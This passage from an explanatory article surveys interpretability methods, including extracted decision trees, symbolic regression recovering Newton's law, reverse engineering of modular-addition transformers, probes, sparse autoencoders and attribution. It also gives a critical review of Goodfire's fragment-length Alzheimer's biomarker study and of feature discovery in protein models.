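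Craven (1996), in *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks*, also extracted trees from a network that predicted exchange rates and one that controlled lifts. The limit of 15 tests was there because, as Craven and Shavlik warned, some networks need very large trees for high fidelity. For example, suppose a network takes two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and gives the remainder when their sum is divided by 113. A person can write this function in one line, but a tree that tests one number at a time needs a separate leaf for each of the 12,769 pairs, because changing either number alone always changes the answer.

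Networks that classify photographs are even harder to replace with a set of rules. Their inputs are the brightness values of individual pixels, and no short list of tests on individual pixels can distinguish a husky from a greyhound.

### Searching for a formula

Symbolic regression searches for a short formula that fits given inputs and outputs. *Explainable AI* (Vinuesa, Brunton and Mengaldo, 2026) describes two main approaches. Genetic programming starts from simple expressions and repeatedly alters and combines the ones that fit best. Sparse regression starts from a list of candidate terms, such as $x$, $x^2$ and $\sin x$, and looks for the fewest that describe the data. It needs relatively little data but can't find a term missing from the list.

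A longer formula can nearly always fit a little better, if only by fitting noise. The search therefore has to trade error against length. Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues (2022), in *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning*, used a program called PySR that compares each formula with the next shorter candidate:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\ell_{\text{shorter}} - \ell}{C - C_{\text{shorter}}}$$

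Here $\ell$ is the error and $C$ is the formula's length in symbols, counting both terms and operators. Suppose going from 9 symbols to 13 cuts the error from 0.80 to 0.04, and going to 17 cuts it to 0.03. The 13-symbol formula scores 0.19 and the 17-symbol formula scores 0.0025, so the last four symbols are probably not worth adding.

Symbolic regression searches for a formula among strings of symbols, and with $M$ symbols there are $M^L$ strings of length $L$. Like Christiano's search for a background text, this search can't proceed by small adjustments, because replacing a plus sign with a multiplication sign changes the formula completely. In practice, symbolic regression works only when the formula is short, and the best way to keep it short is to break the problem into parts.

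### Newton's law from thirty years of orbits

Lemos and colleagues tested whether a program could recover the law of gravitation from the motions of the solar system. They used the positions of 31 bodies (the Sun, the planets and the larger moons) at half-hour intervals from 1980 to 2013, and set aside the last three years for testing.

They first trained a graph network, which represents a system as objects and connections between them. Here the objects were the bodies, and the connections were the 465 pairs of bodies. For every pair, the same small network computed a force from the displacement between the two bodies and one adjustable number for each body. The model added up the forces on each body and divided by that body's number to get an acceleration. Training adjusted the small network and the numbers together until the accelerations matched the data, so the numbers came to act as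 masses. The forerunner of this method, *Learning Symbolic Physics with Graph Networks* (2019), had noted that the messages passed along connections correspond to forces in classical mechanics.

The researchers then ran symbolic regression on the small network alone, using 500 examples of its inputs and outputs. This made the search feasible. One component of Newton's force between two bodies takes 13 symbols to write, and the 11 available symbols can form about 35 trillion strings of that length. PySR tested just over a hundred million formulas. A formula for the acceleration of one body under the pull of the other thirty would take more than 350 symbols, too long for any such search to find. The graph network had already estimated the masses, so the search did not have to fit them again for every formula.

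The formula with the best score was

$$\vec F = -\frac{G\,M_1 M_2}{r^3}\,\vec r$$

This is Newton's law. Since $\vec r$ has length $r$, the force falls with the square of the distance. The formula predicted the orbits better than the network it came from, whose predictions drifted noticeably after several months. When Lemos and colleagues replaced the small network with the formula and estimated the masses again, the average error fell from 9.1% to 1.6%. Disagreeing with the network mostly made TREPAN's trees worse, but this formula disagreed with its network where the network was wrong about the planets.

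Lemos and colleagues built much of the physics into the model from the start. They imposed Newton's second law, that acceleration is force divided by mass, and his third, that two bodies pull on each other with equal and opposite forces. The model used only relative positions, and they randomly rotated the data during training to discourage it from preferring any direction in space. They also had to give PySR the distance $r$ as a separate input, because PySR could only add, subtract, multiply and divide, and calculating a distance from coordinates requires a square root. They still had to find how the force depends on the distance and the two masses, along with the values of the masses and of $G$.

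The data also helped, because the positions in NASA's database are calculated from a model of the solar system that already includes gravity and has been fitted to observations. So the experiment shows that the method can recover a law from clean data when researchers know roughly what form the law takes. The orbit-predicting models that Posner and colleagues cite, which showed no sign of Newton's law, had no such structure built in.

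### How a small transformer adds

In the gravitation study, researchers designed the part of the network that they later turned into a formula. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out an algorithm that a network had learned without anyone designing it, in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. This is probably the most complete reverse engineering of a trained network, although the network was tiny.

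Researchers trained a one-layer transformer, a small version of the type of network behind most language models, to add two numbers and give the remainder when the sum is divided by 113. They used 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs for training. At first the network memorised those pairs and did badly on the rest. After roughly 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%, a delayed jump called "grokking".

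Mathematicians call this kind of sum modular addition, and clocks make it familiar: three hours after ten o'clock is one o'clock. The algorithm that Nanda and colleagues described places each number on a circle and adds by rotating. On a 12-hour clock each hour is 30°, so 10 sits at 300° and 3 sits at 90°. The network stores a number as the cosine and sine of its angle:

- for 10, $\cos 300° = 0.5$ and $\sin 300° = -0.866$
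- for 3, $\cos 90° = 0$ and $\sin 90° = 1$

Two identities from school trigonometry give the cosine and sine of the combined angle:

$$\cos(A+B) = \cos A\cos B - \sin A \sin B = 0 + 0.866 = 0.866$$

$$\sin(A+B) = \sin A\cos B + \cos A \sin B = 0 + 0.5 = 0.5$$

These belong to an angle of 30°, which is one o'clock. The network gets the answer without working out this angle. It gives every possible answer $c$ a score equal to the cosine of the angle between $c$ and the sum, and outputs the answer with the highest score. One o'clock scores 1, twelve and two o'clock each score 0.866, and seven o'clock, on the opposite side, scores −1.

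The right answer wins by a small margin, and with 113 numbers on the circle the closest wrong answers would score 0.998 against its 1. The network widens the margin by using several circles at once, with the numbers spaced differently on each. Suppose a second clock moves 150° per hour instead of 30°. The right answer, one o'clock, still scores 1 on it, but the neighbouring hours score −0.866. Adding the two clocks' scores gives one o'clock 2 and its neighbours 0, and no wrong answer gets more than 1. The network trained on 113 used five circles. With $w_k = 2\pi k/113$, its score for an answer $c$ is approximately a weighted sum of $\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$ over $k = 14, 35, 41, 42$ and $52$.

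Nanda and colleagues gave several kinds of evidence that the network works this way. Only six of 56 possible frequencies had substantial weight in how the network stores its input numbers, and its later steps made significant use of five of those six. The sum of five cosines accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's 1.4 million output scores. Of the network's 512 neurons, 433 followed a simple pattern at a single frequency.

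The strongest evidence came from interventions, in which researchers change something inside a model to see whether its output changes as an explanation predicts. According to the explanation, the output depends on only ten directions in the neurons' activations, a cosine and a sine for each of five frequencies. When the researchers removed those ten, the loss rose from 0.00000024 to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 the model would have scored by giving all 113 answers equal probability. When they kept those ten and removed everything else, the loss fell by half, so everything else had been making the predictions worse.

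The explanation also helped account for the sudden jump in accuracy. Nanda and colleagues tracked the five frequencies during training and found that the network had been building the algorithm gradually since about pass 1,400, long before the jump, which came when training removed the memorised answers.

### What later work corrected

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, reported that a slightly different transformer averages the two points instead of multiplying their coordinates. For 10 and 3, the average is the point (0.25, 0.067), which lies inside the circle at an angle of 15°. Doubling that angle gives 30°, or one o'clock again. They named this the "pizza" algorithm and the original the "clock". The pizza algorithm fails when the numbers are opposite each other on the clock face. For example, 10 and 4 average to the centre, and so do 11 and 5, although their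 sums are different. Extra circles make up for most of these failures. Accuracy was 32.8% with one circle and 91.4% with three.

Zhong and colleagues concluded that small changes in design could lead networks to different algorithms. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) disagree in *On the geometry and topology of representations*. They examined hundreds of trained networks, as well as two that Zhong's team had published, one labelled a clock and the other a pizza. In both designs, the first layer of neurons added a wave for one number to a wave for the other, which puts the sums on a pizza-like disc. They concluded that the clock is possible in theory but "does not occur naturally in practice". If so, the multiplication in the worked example above gives the right result, but the network computes it differently.

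Nanda and colleagues had also left a gap in the middle, as Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, noted. They had described what goes into the layer of neurons and what comes out, but not how the layer turns one into the other. Yip and colleagues found that in pizza networks each neuron contributes something like a thin rectangle under a curve. Together the rectangles approximate an integral:

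$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi} \mathrm{ReLU}\!\left[\cos\!\left(\tfrac{w}{2}(a+b)+\phi\right)\right]\cos(wc+2\phi)\,d\phi = \tfrac{2}{3}\cos(w(a+b-c))$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and $\phi$ is an offset that varies from neuron to neuron. The right-hand side is the score for the answer $c$, so the layer does the trigonometry by adding up areas.

These corrections left the circles, the few frequencies and the final scores in place but changed the explanation of the middle step. The interventions had shown which frequencies the network used and which directions the output depended on, but either method of computing the sum would have passed those tests. Resolving this took more than two years, even though the network had only one layer and everyone understood its task.

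Other work has extended the result. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) shows how a network's random initial weights determine which frequencies it uses after training. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) finds similar periodic features in an image-generating model that does modular arithmetic with images.

### Why not train a readable model in the first place?

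Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued in 2019 that for high-stakes decisions, such as bail or medical treatment, people should train readable models instead of explaining opaque ones. An explanation that always agreed with the network would make the network unnecessary. If the explanation agrees only 90% of the time, it is wrong about the network in one case out of ten, and the person relying on it can't tell which cases those are.

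Rudin also rejected the common belief that readable models must predict worse. When the inputs are few and meaningful, such as age or number of past offences, many different models tend to predict about equally well, and some of them are likely to be simple. In her best-known example, a list of three rules about age, sex and past offences predicted rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS, a proprietary risk score that American courts use.

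In Craven and Shavlik's table, C4.5's readable trees did worse than the networks on all four tasks, by 13.5 percentage points on heart disease. This is limited evidence against her, because it covers only one tree-growing program from the 1990s. When Craven and Shavlik chose the size of each network, they also considered using no hidden units. Such a network is little more than a weighted sum of its inputs, and a doctor could read one with only 13 inputs.

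On photographs and ordinary text, networks perform much better than formulas or rules. Programmers spent decades writing rules for translation and object recognition, but their programs never came close to the performance of today's networks.

Halverson (2026) writes in *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence* that linear models and small decision trees often match deep networks on structured mathematical data, and advises physicists to always try the simple model first.

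The results from TREPAN and from the orbits suggest a third option, which is to train the network, extract the tree or formula, and then discard the network. Rudin's complaint about fidelity no longer applies, because the tree itself makes the decisions instead of explaining a network that does. On protein-coding DNA, the extracted tree was slightly more accurate than C4.5's and had 10 tests instead of 155, though its tests were long. For the bank, the sensible course is probably to try a simple model and an extracted one, and to keep the network only if it predicts repayment much better than both.

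### From a pattern to a conjecture

A network can also be useful even if nobody extracts a full replacement for it. Halverson describes how mathematicians and physicists use models to find conjectures. They train a model to predict one quantity from several others. If it succeeds, the quantities are probably related. The researchers then look for the inputs that affect the prediction most, state a precise relationship and try to prove it.

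The best-known case concerns knots. Researchers at DeepMind and their mathematical collaborators trained a network to predict a knot's signature $\sigma$, a whole number from algebra, from measurements of the knot's geometry. Only a handful of the measurements mattered. The mathematicians combined them into a new quantity, the slope, which was roughly twice the signature. Their first precise conjecture fitted several large datasets, but they then constructed knots that broke it. The version they proved includes another geometric quantity:

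$$|2\sigma(K) - \mathrm{slope}(K)| \le c\,\frac{\mathrm{vol}(K)}{\mathrm{inj}(K)^3}$$

Here vol is the volume of the space around the knot $K$, inj measures how narrow that space gets, and $c$ is a constant. The mathematicians used the network as a hint about where to look, then established the result about knots by proof.

Halverson and colleagues had earlier done something similar in string theory, with a simple model instead of a deep network. They studied a collection of about $4 \times 10^{755}$ possible geometries for the universe's extra dimensions. They used logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum into a probability, to form a conjecture about when a symmetry called $E_6$ appears, and then proved it.

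More recently, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) conjectured in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that modular addition networks of different designs and depths use versions of one method. They compare it to the Chinese remainder theorem, a result about recovering a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only whole number from 0 to 90 that leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. Just as each remainder narrows down the candidates, each frequency in the networks narrows the answer to a group of numbers that lie close together on its circle. The right answer is the one number that all the groups share.

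They also proved how many randomly chosen frequencies this takes. Suppose the right answer has to beat every other by a tenth of the maximum score, with a probability of at least one half. Four frequencies are then enough for addition with 113 numbers, and eight for addition with 12,769, so squaring the size of the problem doubles the number of frequencies. In trained networks, too, this number grew with the logarithm of the problem's size.

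McCracken and colleagues conjecture that networks that learn other operations of this general type, such as combining two shuffles of a pack of cards, will use the same method. An earlier proposal for a single algorithm across such tasks failed when other researchers examined networks trained on shuffles, so this one needs testing too. The conjecture is also only about networks, not about anything in nature.

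### What the successes have in common

The successful formulas all involve few variables. Newton's law relates a force to two masses and a distance, modular addition has two inputs, and the knot inequality connects four quantities. The researchers also knew a lot about the structure beforehand. Lemos and colleagues knew that forces act between pairs of bodies, and Nanda and colleagues knew exactly what function their network computed. In both studies they could recognise the right answer, which someone looking for an unknown law can't do.

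Each problem also had a short, correct answer, and a better method can't find one where none exists. Heart disease may not have one. TREPAN's trees for it had about twelve tests and still gave a different answer from the network for about one patient in seventeen.

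## How are concepts found inside a large model?

Many networks have no short formula or tree that could replace them, but researchers can still look for the concepts such a network uses by studying its activations. If they suspect that a property matters, they train a probe to detect it in the activations. To find properties that nobody has named, they train a sparse autoencoder, then use attribution to estimate which of those properties affect a particular output.

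A toy network shows how the methods fit together. It labels photographs of dogs, and one of its layers has only three neurons. For a photograph of a husky, their activations are 3.6, 4.8 and 2.

### Testing for a property one already suspects

A probe is a small classifier that reads a chosen property from a model's activations. Suppose researchers suspect that the three-neuron layer records whether there is snow in the picture. They take a few thousand photographs that people have already marked as snowy or not, run the network on each, save the activations, and fit this formula:

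$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{a}+b)}}$$

Here $p$ is the probability that the photograph shows snow, $\mathbf{a}$ is the list of activations, $\mathbf{w}$ holds one weight for each activation, and $b$ is a constant. Fitting the probe changes only $\mathbf{w}$ and $b$, not the network. If it gives $\mathbf{w} = (0, 0, 1)$ and $b = -1$, the husky photograph gets $\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{a}+b = 1$, so $p$ is 0.73. The researchers then test the probe on photographs they didn't use to fit it.

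Probes have to be small because a large one could learn to detect the concept itself. A large enough network can detect snow from raw pixels, so a large probe's success would reveal little about the layer it was fitted to. A useful check is to fit the same small probe to the raw pixels. If it does just as well there, the model has not made snow any easier to detect.

A successful probe shows that the layer contains the information, but later layers may ignore it. The dog network could record snow and still base its answer entirely on ears and fur. A probe is also limited to finding concepts that someone has thought to look for.

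### Finding features that nobody has named

The obvious way to look for unknown concepts is to examine one neuron at a time and see which inputs activate it. This often fails because a single neuron tends to respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is that networks represent more concepts than they have neurons, so each concept gets a direction, a fixed pattern across many neurons, instead of a neuron of its own. In the toy layer, four concepts share three neurons:

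| Concept | Direction |
|---|---|
| Grass | (1, 0, 0) |
| Dog collar | (0, 1, 0) |
| Wolf-like face | (0.6, 0.8, 0) |
| Snow | (0, 0, 1) |

The first neuron responds to grass and also to wolf-like faces, so someone who sees only its value of 3.6 can't tell which is in the picture.

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. *PairSAE* (2026), which applies the method to a model of protein structure, gives the usual construction:

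$$\mathbf{h} = \mathrm{ReLU}(\mathbf{E}\,\mathbf{a} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{a}} = \mathbf{D}\,\mathbf{h} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}$$

The vector $\mathbf{h}$ has one number for each feature, which measures how strongly that feature is present. The matrix $\mathbf{E}$ computes these strengths from the activations $\mathbf{a}$, and ReLU sets any negative ones to zero. The matrix $\mathbf{D}$ is the dictionary, with one column for the direction of each feature. Multiplying $\mathbf{D}$ by $\mathbf{h}$ adds up the features that are present, which gives $\hat{\mathbf{a}}$, the reconstruction of the original activations. The two $\mathbf{b}$ terms are constants. Training adjusts the matrices and constants together to minimise a loss:

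$$L = \lVert \mathbf{a} - \hat{\mathbf{a}} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_j h_j$$

The first term is the reconstruction error, the sum of the squared differences between the real and rebuilt activations. The second term is the sparsity constraint, which adds a penalty for each feature in use, proportional to its strength $h_j$. The number $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. Each column of $\mathbf{D}$ must have length one, because otherwise the autoencoder could double the columns and halve the strengths, which would reduce the penalty without changing the reconstruction.

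The husky photograph can be written exactly as two features:

$$(3.6,\ 4.8,\ 2) = 6 \times (0.6,\ 0.8,\ 0) + 2 \times (0,\ 0,\ 1)$$

A wolf-like face at strength 6 plus snow at strength 2 reconstructs these activations with no error. So does a combination of grass at 3.6, a collar at 4.8 and snow at 2. The penalty is $\lambda$ times the sum of the strengths. With $\lambda = 0.1$, it is 0.8 for the two-feature version and 1.04 for the three-feature version, so training favours the two-feature version.

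This preference relies on a few concepts at a time being enough to explain most inputs, which may not be true. A greyhound in a collar, standing on grass with patches of snow, could produce the same three numbers, and the autoencoder would still explain them with a wolf-like face.

The penalty also makes features look slightly weaker than they are. Lowering the wolf-like face feature from 6 to 5.95 adds 0.0025 to the error but reduces the penalty by 0.005, so training lowers it. Many recent autoencoders avoid this by dropping the penalty and keeping only the strongest features. *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* (2026) describes one for ESMC, a protein model with 6 billion parameters. ESMC represents each amino acid in a protein by 2,560 numbers, and the autoencoder rewrites them using exactly 64 of 16,384 features. A variant called BatchTopK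 sets the limit for a whole batch of inputs, so a complicated input can use more features than a simple one.

Training needs no labels, so the features have numbers instead of names. To name a feature, a researcher compares inputs that activate it with inputs that don't. Language models now do much of this work. For ESMC, GPT-5 described all 16,384 features and sorted them into 14 categories. For example, it linked 2,984 features to sites where proteins bind other molecules and 1,189 to catalytic function.

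*Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) notes that sparse autoencoders tend to do worse than probes at detecting a known property. This is not surprising, since only the probe trains on labelled examples of that property. But an autoencoder can find concepts no one would have labelled, and *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025) argues for using autoencoders this way.

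### Seeing which features drive an output

An autoencoder may find thousands of features in a layer, most of which have nothing to do with the output a researcher cares about. Attribution estimates how much each one contributes. A common version multiplies a feature's strength by its effect on the output:

$$A_j = h_j \,\frac{\partial y}{\partial h_j}$$

Here $y$ is the output, such as the network's score for "husky", and the derivative is the rate at which $y$ changes as feature $j$ gets stronger. Suppose the score rises by 0.5 for each unit of wolf-like face and by 1.2 for each unit of snow. The contributions are then $6 \times 0.5 = 3$ and $2 \times 1.2 = 2.4$. Snow supplies nearly half of the total, so the network may be less reliable on huskies standing on grass.

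Attribution takes little compute because software can calculate the derivatives for all features in one pass through the network. But it assumes that the output keeps changing at the same rate as the feature shrinks to zero. Suppose that increasing the snow feature's strength raises the score only up to a strength of 1. At strength 2 the derivative is zero, so the feature's attribution is also zero, even though removing it completely would lower the score.

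Researchers can catch this error with an intervention. In the toy layer, they would set snow to zero, which changes the activations from (3.6, 4.8, 2) to (3.6, 4.8, 0), and run the rest of the network again. Interventions require a separate run for each feature, so researchers often use attribution to choose candidates and interventions to check them.

### Looking for Alzheimer's disease in blood

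*Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers*, published in January 2026 by Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability tools and services, describes one case from probes to a test on new people. Goodfire's partner in the study, Prima Mente, had built Pleiades, a model that can help detect Alzheimer's disease from a blood sample.

When cells die, they release short fragments of DNA into the blood. The fragments carry some information about the cells they came from. Their methylation, the pattern of small chemical tags on the DNA, differs between cell types, and their length is also informative. Inside a cell, DNA winds around protein spools called nucleosomes. About 147 base pairs (the units of DNA length) wrap around each spool, and a short linker joins it to the next. Enzymes cut most easily between spools, so many fragments are about 167 base pairs long.

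Pleiades has 7 billion parameters and trained on 1.9 trillion tokens, each representing one letter of DNA or one methyl tag. It learned to predict the next token, as a language model does, and then trained further on reconstructing sequences. According to the 2025 preprint *Human whole epigenome modelling for clinical applications with Pleiades*, the training data are proprietary, so outsiders can't search them.

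To detect Alzheimer's, Prima Mente used more than 30 billion DNA fragments from 81 people in an Oxford University study, about half of whom had a diagnosis. The patients and healthy people were well matched in age and sex. The company kept only fragments from regions of the genome where methylation differs between cell types that matter in the disease. Pleiades turned each fragment into a list of activations. A second network combined these into one list for each region, then one for each person, and predicted whether the person had Alzheimer's.

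Goodfire began with probes on the last layer of Pleiades. The probes could accurately recover a fragment's methylation and length, but were less successful with its position in the genome. The predictions could therefore have depended on either methylation or length. The researchers expected methylation to matter most, because earlier work had linked it to Alzheimer's.

They then trained a BatchTopK autoencoder on the same layer and used attribution to trace the disease predictions back to its features. Nine features accounted for most of the classification performance, and all nine correlated strongly with fragment length. The probes could not have shown this, because they had detected both properties in the layer.

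The researchers also compressed the activations to three dimensions and plotted them. Fragments of increasing length lay along a U-shaped curve, and some lengths where the curve bent unusually, including 167 base pairs, matched known biology. How much weight this match deserves is unclear, because the researchers describe the curvature at 167 as a minimum in one passage and as a peak in another. The plot did give them ranges of length to measure next.

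### From nine features to eleven measurements

The researchers now knew roughly what to measure, so they no longer needed Pleiades. They chose seven measures of fragment length, such as the median and the share of fragments too short to wrap around a nucleosome. They calculated each one in 354 regions of the genome, which gave $7 \times 354 = 2{,}478$ candidate measurements for every person. They replaced each value with its rank among the person's regions, so that a blood sample with shorter fragments everywhere would not stand out for that reason alone.

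To choose among the candidates, they drew 100 random samples of people from the training group, with repeats allowed, and looked in each sample for measurements that helped separate patients from healthy people. Eleven did so in at least 90 samples. A logistic regression on those eleven then gave each person a score. The regression has the same form as the probe for snow, but uses blood measurements instead of activations.

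They tested the classifier on 25 people from a separate group called OPTIMA and reported its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the chance that the classifier scores a randomly chosen patient higher than a randomly chosen healthy person. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

For example, suppose three patients score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and three healthy people score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. There are nine ways to pair a patient with a healthy person. The first patient outscores all three healthy people, and each of the others outscores two. Seven of the nine pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 7/9, or 0.78.

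The length classifier happened to get this same figure on the 25 new people. For comparison, Goodfire put other kinds of measurement through the same selection procedure. The "cell types" classifier uses estimates of how much of the DNA came from each type of cell.

| Measurements used | AUROC on new people | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56 to 0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29 to 0.79 |
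| Cell types | 0.54 | 0.31 to 0.78 |
| Length and methylation | 0.84 | 0.67 to 0.99 |
| Length and cell types | 0.83 | 0.65 to 0.96 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66 to 0.97 |

### Does the simple classifier describe Pleiades?

Goodfire describes the simple classifier as a distillation of Pleiades, but the study's text doesn't report its fidelity, meaning how often the two agree about individual patients. Unlike TREPAN's trees, which were trained on a network's outputs, this logistic regression seems to have been trained on the patients' diagnoses. Its AUROC therefore measures how well fragment length predicts the disease, and is little evidence of how closely the classifier follows Pleiades.

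Similar AUROCs wouldn't be enough to answer this question. If we swap the scores of the first and third of the three patients above, the AUROC is still 0.78, but the two sets of scores rank those two patients in opposite order.

The text also gives no AUROC for Pleiades itself. Decoding Bio's *BioByte 146*, a newsletter, puts it at about 0.82. The trade publication GEN reports an 89% "success rate" for early Alzheimer's and Parkinson's together, which rises to 97% when protein markers are added. It is unclear whether any of these figures is for the same 25 people. If Pleiades scores about 0.82 on them, the combined simple classifier matches it, and a clinic would have little reason to use a model with seven billion parameters. Equal scores would not show that the two use the same signal, because a classifier that had found a different signal could also match Pleiades.

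The evidence that Pleiades relies on length comes from the nine features and the attribution. An intervention would strengthen the case. For example, researchers could shorten some of a patient's fragments, keep the methylation as close to unchanged as possible, and see whether the prediction changes. Goodfire's *How we identified a novel class of biomarkers for Alzheimer’s detection*, a page for prospective customers, mentions removing the main signals to expose weaker ones, but gives no results.

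### Does fragment length reveal Alzheimer's disease?

The classifier has to tell people apart, and the thirty billion fragments came from only 81 of them. Even if none of the 2,478 candidate measurements were related to Alzheimer's, about 25 would by chance differ between patients and healthy people at the 1% significance level. Repeated sampling gives limited protection because all 100 samples come from the same 81 people, so a coincidence among them will appear in most samples.

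The 25 new people are a better safeguard, since coincidences in the first group should not recur in the second, but 25 is very few. If 12 of them were patients, there would be 156 pairs of one patient and one non-patient, and moving a single patient from the top of the ranking to the bottom would lower the AUROC by 0.08. The interval therefore runs from 0.56, slightly better than guessing, to 0.95, which would be excellent. The intervals for length and methylation overlap from 0.56 to 0.79, so the study can't establish its main claim that length generalises better.

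Goodfire acknowledges that the signal may be a confounder, something that differs between the patients and the healthy people without being part of the disease. Fragment length is especially prone to confounding. *Circulating Cell-free DNA Fragmentomics Detection and Beyond* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) explains that the type of blood tube and the delay before processing can change the lengths. If blood sits too long in an ordinary tube, white blood cells release their own DNA into the sample. *The Potential of cfDNA as Biomarker*, a 2025 review, recommends special tubes when the delay is six hours or more.

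Liu and colleagues describe a study in which short fragments became more common half an hour after healthy people ate, and less common after two hours. If a memory clinic saw its patients after lunch and the healthy volunteers came in before breakfast, a classifier could learn to separate the two groups by whether they had recently eaten.

Nothing suggests that this happened in Oxford. The ranking step removes any change that affects all regions equally, but probably not the effect of extra DNA from white blood cells, which would change some regions more than others. The OPTIMA group also differed in age, method of diagnosis and possibly sample handling, so an effect of sample handling in the first group would not necessarily recur. But OPTIMA is the Oxford Project to Investigate Memory and Ageing, and a group from another country would have been a harder test.

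The researchers also tested the final classifier on people in a Parkinson's disease dataset, where it got an AUROC of 0.51, with an interval of 0.41 to 0.62. They take this as a sign that it detects Alzheimer's specifically rather than brain disease in general. They may be right, but the result would be the same if the classifier had failed to transfer to another set of blood samples. Testing it on samples from people with either disease, all collected and handled the same way by one laboratory, would distinguish the two explanations.

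Liu and colleagues point out that a high AUROC would still not make a good screening test. Suppose a test catches 80% of patients and correctly clears 80% of healthy people, and 5% of the people tested have the disease. Out of 1,000 people, it would flag 40 patients and 190 healthy people, so only about one in six of the people flagged would be ill.

### Was it new, and has anyone repeated it?

Goodfire's *Life Sciences* page calls the result the "first major finding in the natural sciences" to come from reverse-engineering a foundation model. The study itself calls the work an early proof of concept.

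The link between fragment length and Alzheimer's was already partly known. A review by Liu and colleagues, published four months before Goodfire's study, describes earlier exploratory work in which patients had significantly lower concentrations of fragments around 166 and 500 base pairs. Cancer researchers had used fragment lengths for years, and the Goodfire team drew on their work when choosing its seven measures. Anyone who thought to try these measures on Alzheimer's could have run the regression without Pleiades.

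Still, the team had expected methylation to dominate, and the model's features pointed to length instead. Goodfire calls this "hypothesis triage", which seems a fair description. A laboratory can't follow up thousands of possible signals, so an analysis that helps it prioritize a good one is useful even if someone had already noticed that signal.

Simpler measurements of fragment length don't always show a difference. *Advancing Personalized Medicine in Alzheimer's Disease*, another 2025 study, compared 35 patients with 35 healthy people and found no significant difference in median fragment size (167 and 165 base pairs). This is consistent with Goodfire's result, because each of Goodfire's eleven measurements concerns one region of the genome and could differ while the overall median stays the same.

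As of early December 2026, no one appears to have published a replication of the eleven-measurement classifier. Goodfire says validation in larger groups is under way, and GEN reports that Prima Mente is running a clinical study of Pleiades at 15 UK sites.

The best independent evidence that DNA fragments in blood carry some information about Alzheimer's comes from a project that studied them in 1,446 people. Its public data record, *Genomic and fragmentomic landscapes of cell-free DNA in aging and disease*, reports that fragment patterns detected the disease in an analysis of 645 people. The record gives no accuracy figure, and the project did not test Goodfire's measurements. It also reports altered patterns in vascular and inflammatory diseases, so a useful test would have to distinguish Alzheimer's from those.

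### Features in protein and DNA models

In biology, researchers have applied sparse autoencoders most widely to protein models. Protein models have an advantage over Pleiades as test cases because biologists have spent decades recording what particular parts of proteins do, and can compare the features an autoencoder finds with those records.

ESM-2 is a model that learned to fill in missing amino acids in protein sequences. In 2024 Elana Simon and James Zou found features in it that matched binding sites, structural motifs and functional domains listed in databases, and they found far fewer matches for individual neurons. Goodfire and the developers of Evo 2, a model trained on DNA from all domains of life, found features that marked the boundaries between coding and non-coding parts of genes, and others that marked viral DNA inside bacterial genomes. Neither model was given labels for these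 things during training, but biologists already knew about all of them, so the results mainly show that the method can recover real biology.

The share of features that match known biology depends heavily on how strict the test is. *RumiFold* (2026) describes a language model that learned to predict the shapes of proteins. Its developers trained an autoencoder with 16,384 features on the model's internal memory and compared the features with records for 100,000 proteins, covering more than 9,000 possible labels. Under their matching rule, 13.7% of the active features received a label, compared with 1.1% for an untrained autoencoder. Most of the labelled features detected a particular protein family or a domain, a section that many proteins share. GPT-5, by contrast, had written a description for every one of ESMC's 16,384 features.

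Some of the other 86% of RumiFold's features may correspond to biology that no one has recorded. *MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model* reports that the main database of short functional patterns in proteins had only about 350 entries in 2025, because each takes a great deal of laboratory work to establish. Other unlabelled features are probably mixtures of several concepts or accidents of training, and the lack of a matching record doesn't distinguish these from new biology.

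One way to test whether a proposed label describes a feature is to turn the label into a prediction that could fail, as *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* does. If a feature detects zinc-binding sites, it should respond to a zinc-binding protein that wasn't used to choose the label. When the label refers to something biologists have never observed, only an experiment on real proteins can show whether that thing exists.

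*Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction* studies what keeps nanobodies, which are small antibody fragments, stable when heated. Some of the model's features linked to high stability responded to parts of the molecule already known to matter, including the chemical bridges that hold it together. Others pointed to amino acids that no one had connected with stability. The paper proposes candidates for experiments but does not test them. To confirm one of these amino acids matters, a laboratory would replace it, make the altered nanobody, and measure the temperature at which it unfolds. There seem to be few, if any, published confirmations of this kind for features first found by an autoencoder.

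## Can people learn what only a model knows?

A label for a feature relies on existing words, so labelling works best for familiar concepts. If a model has a concept that people lack, researchers can instead show experts examples of it and test whether they learn it. The best-known attempt was in chess, where programs have long beaten the best players and experts are used to learning from examples.

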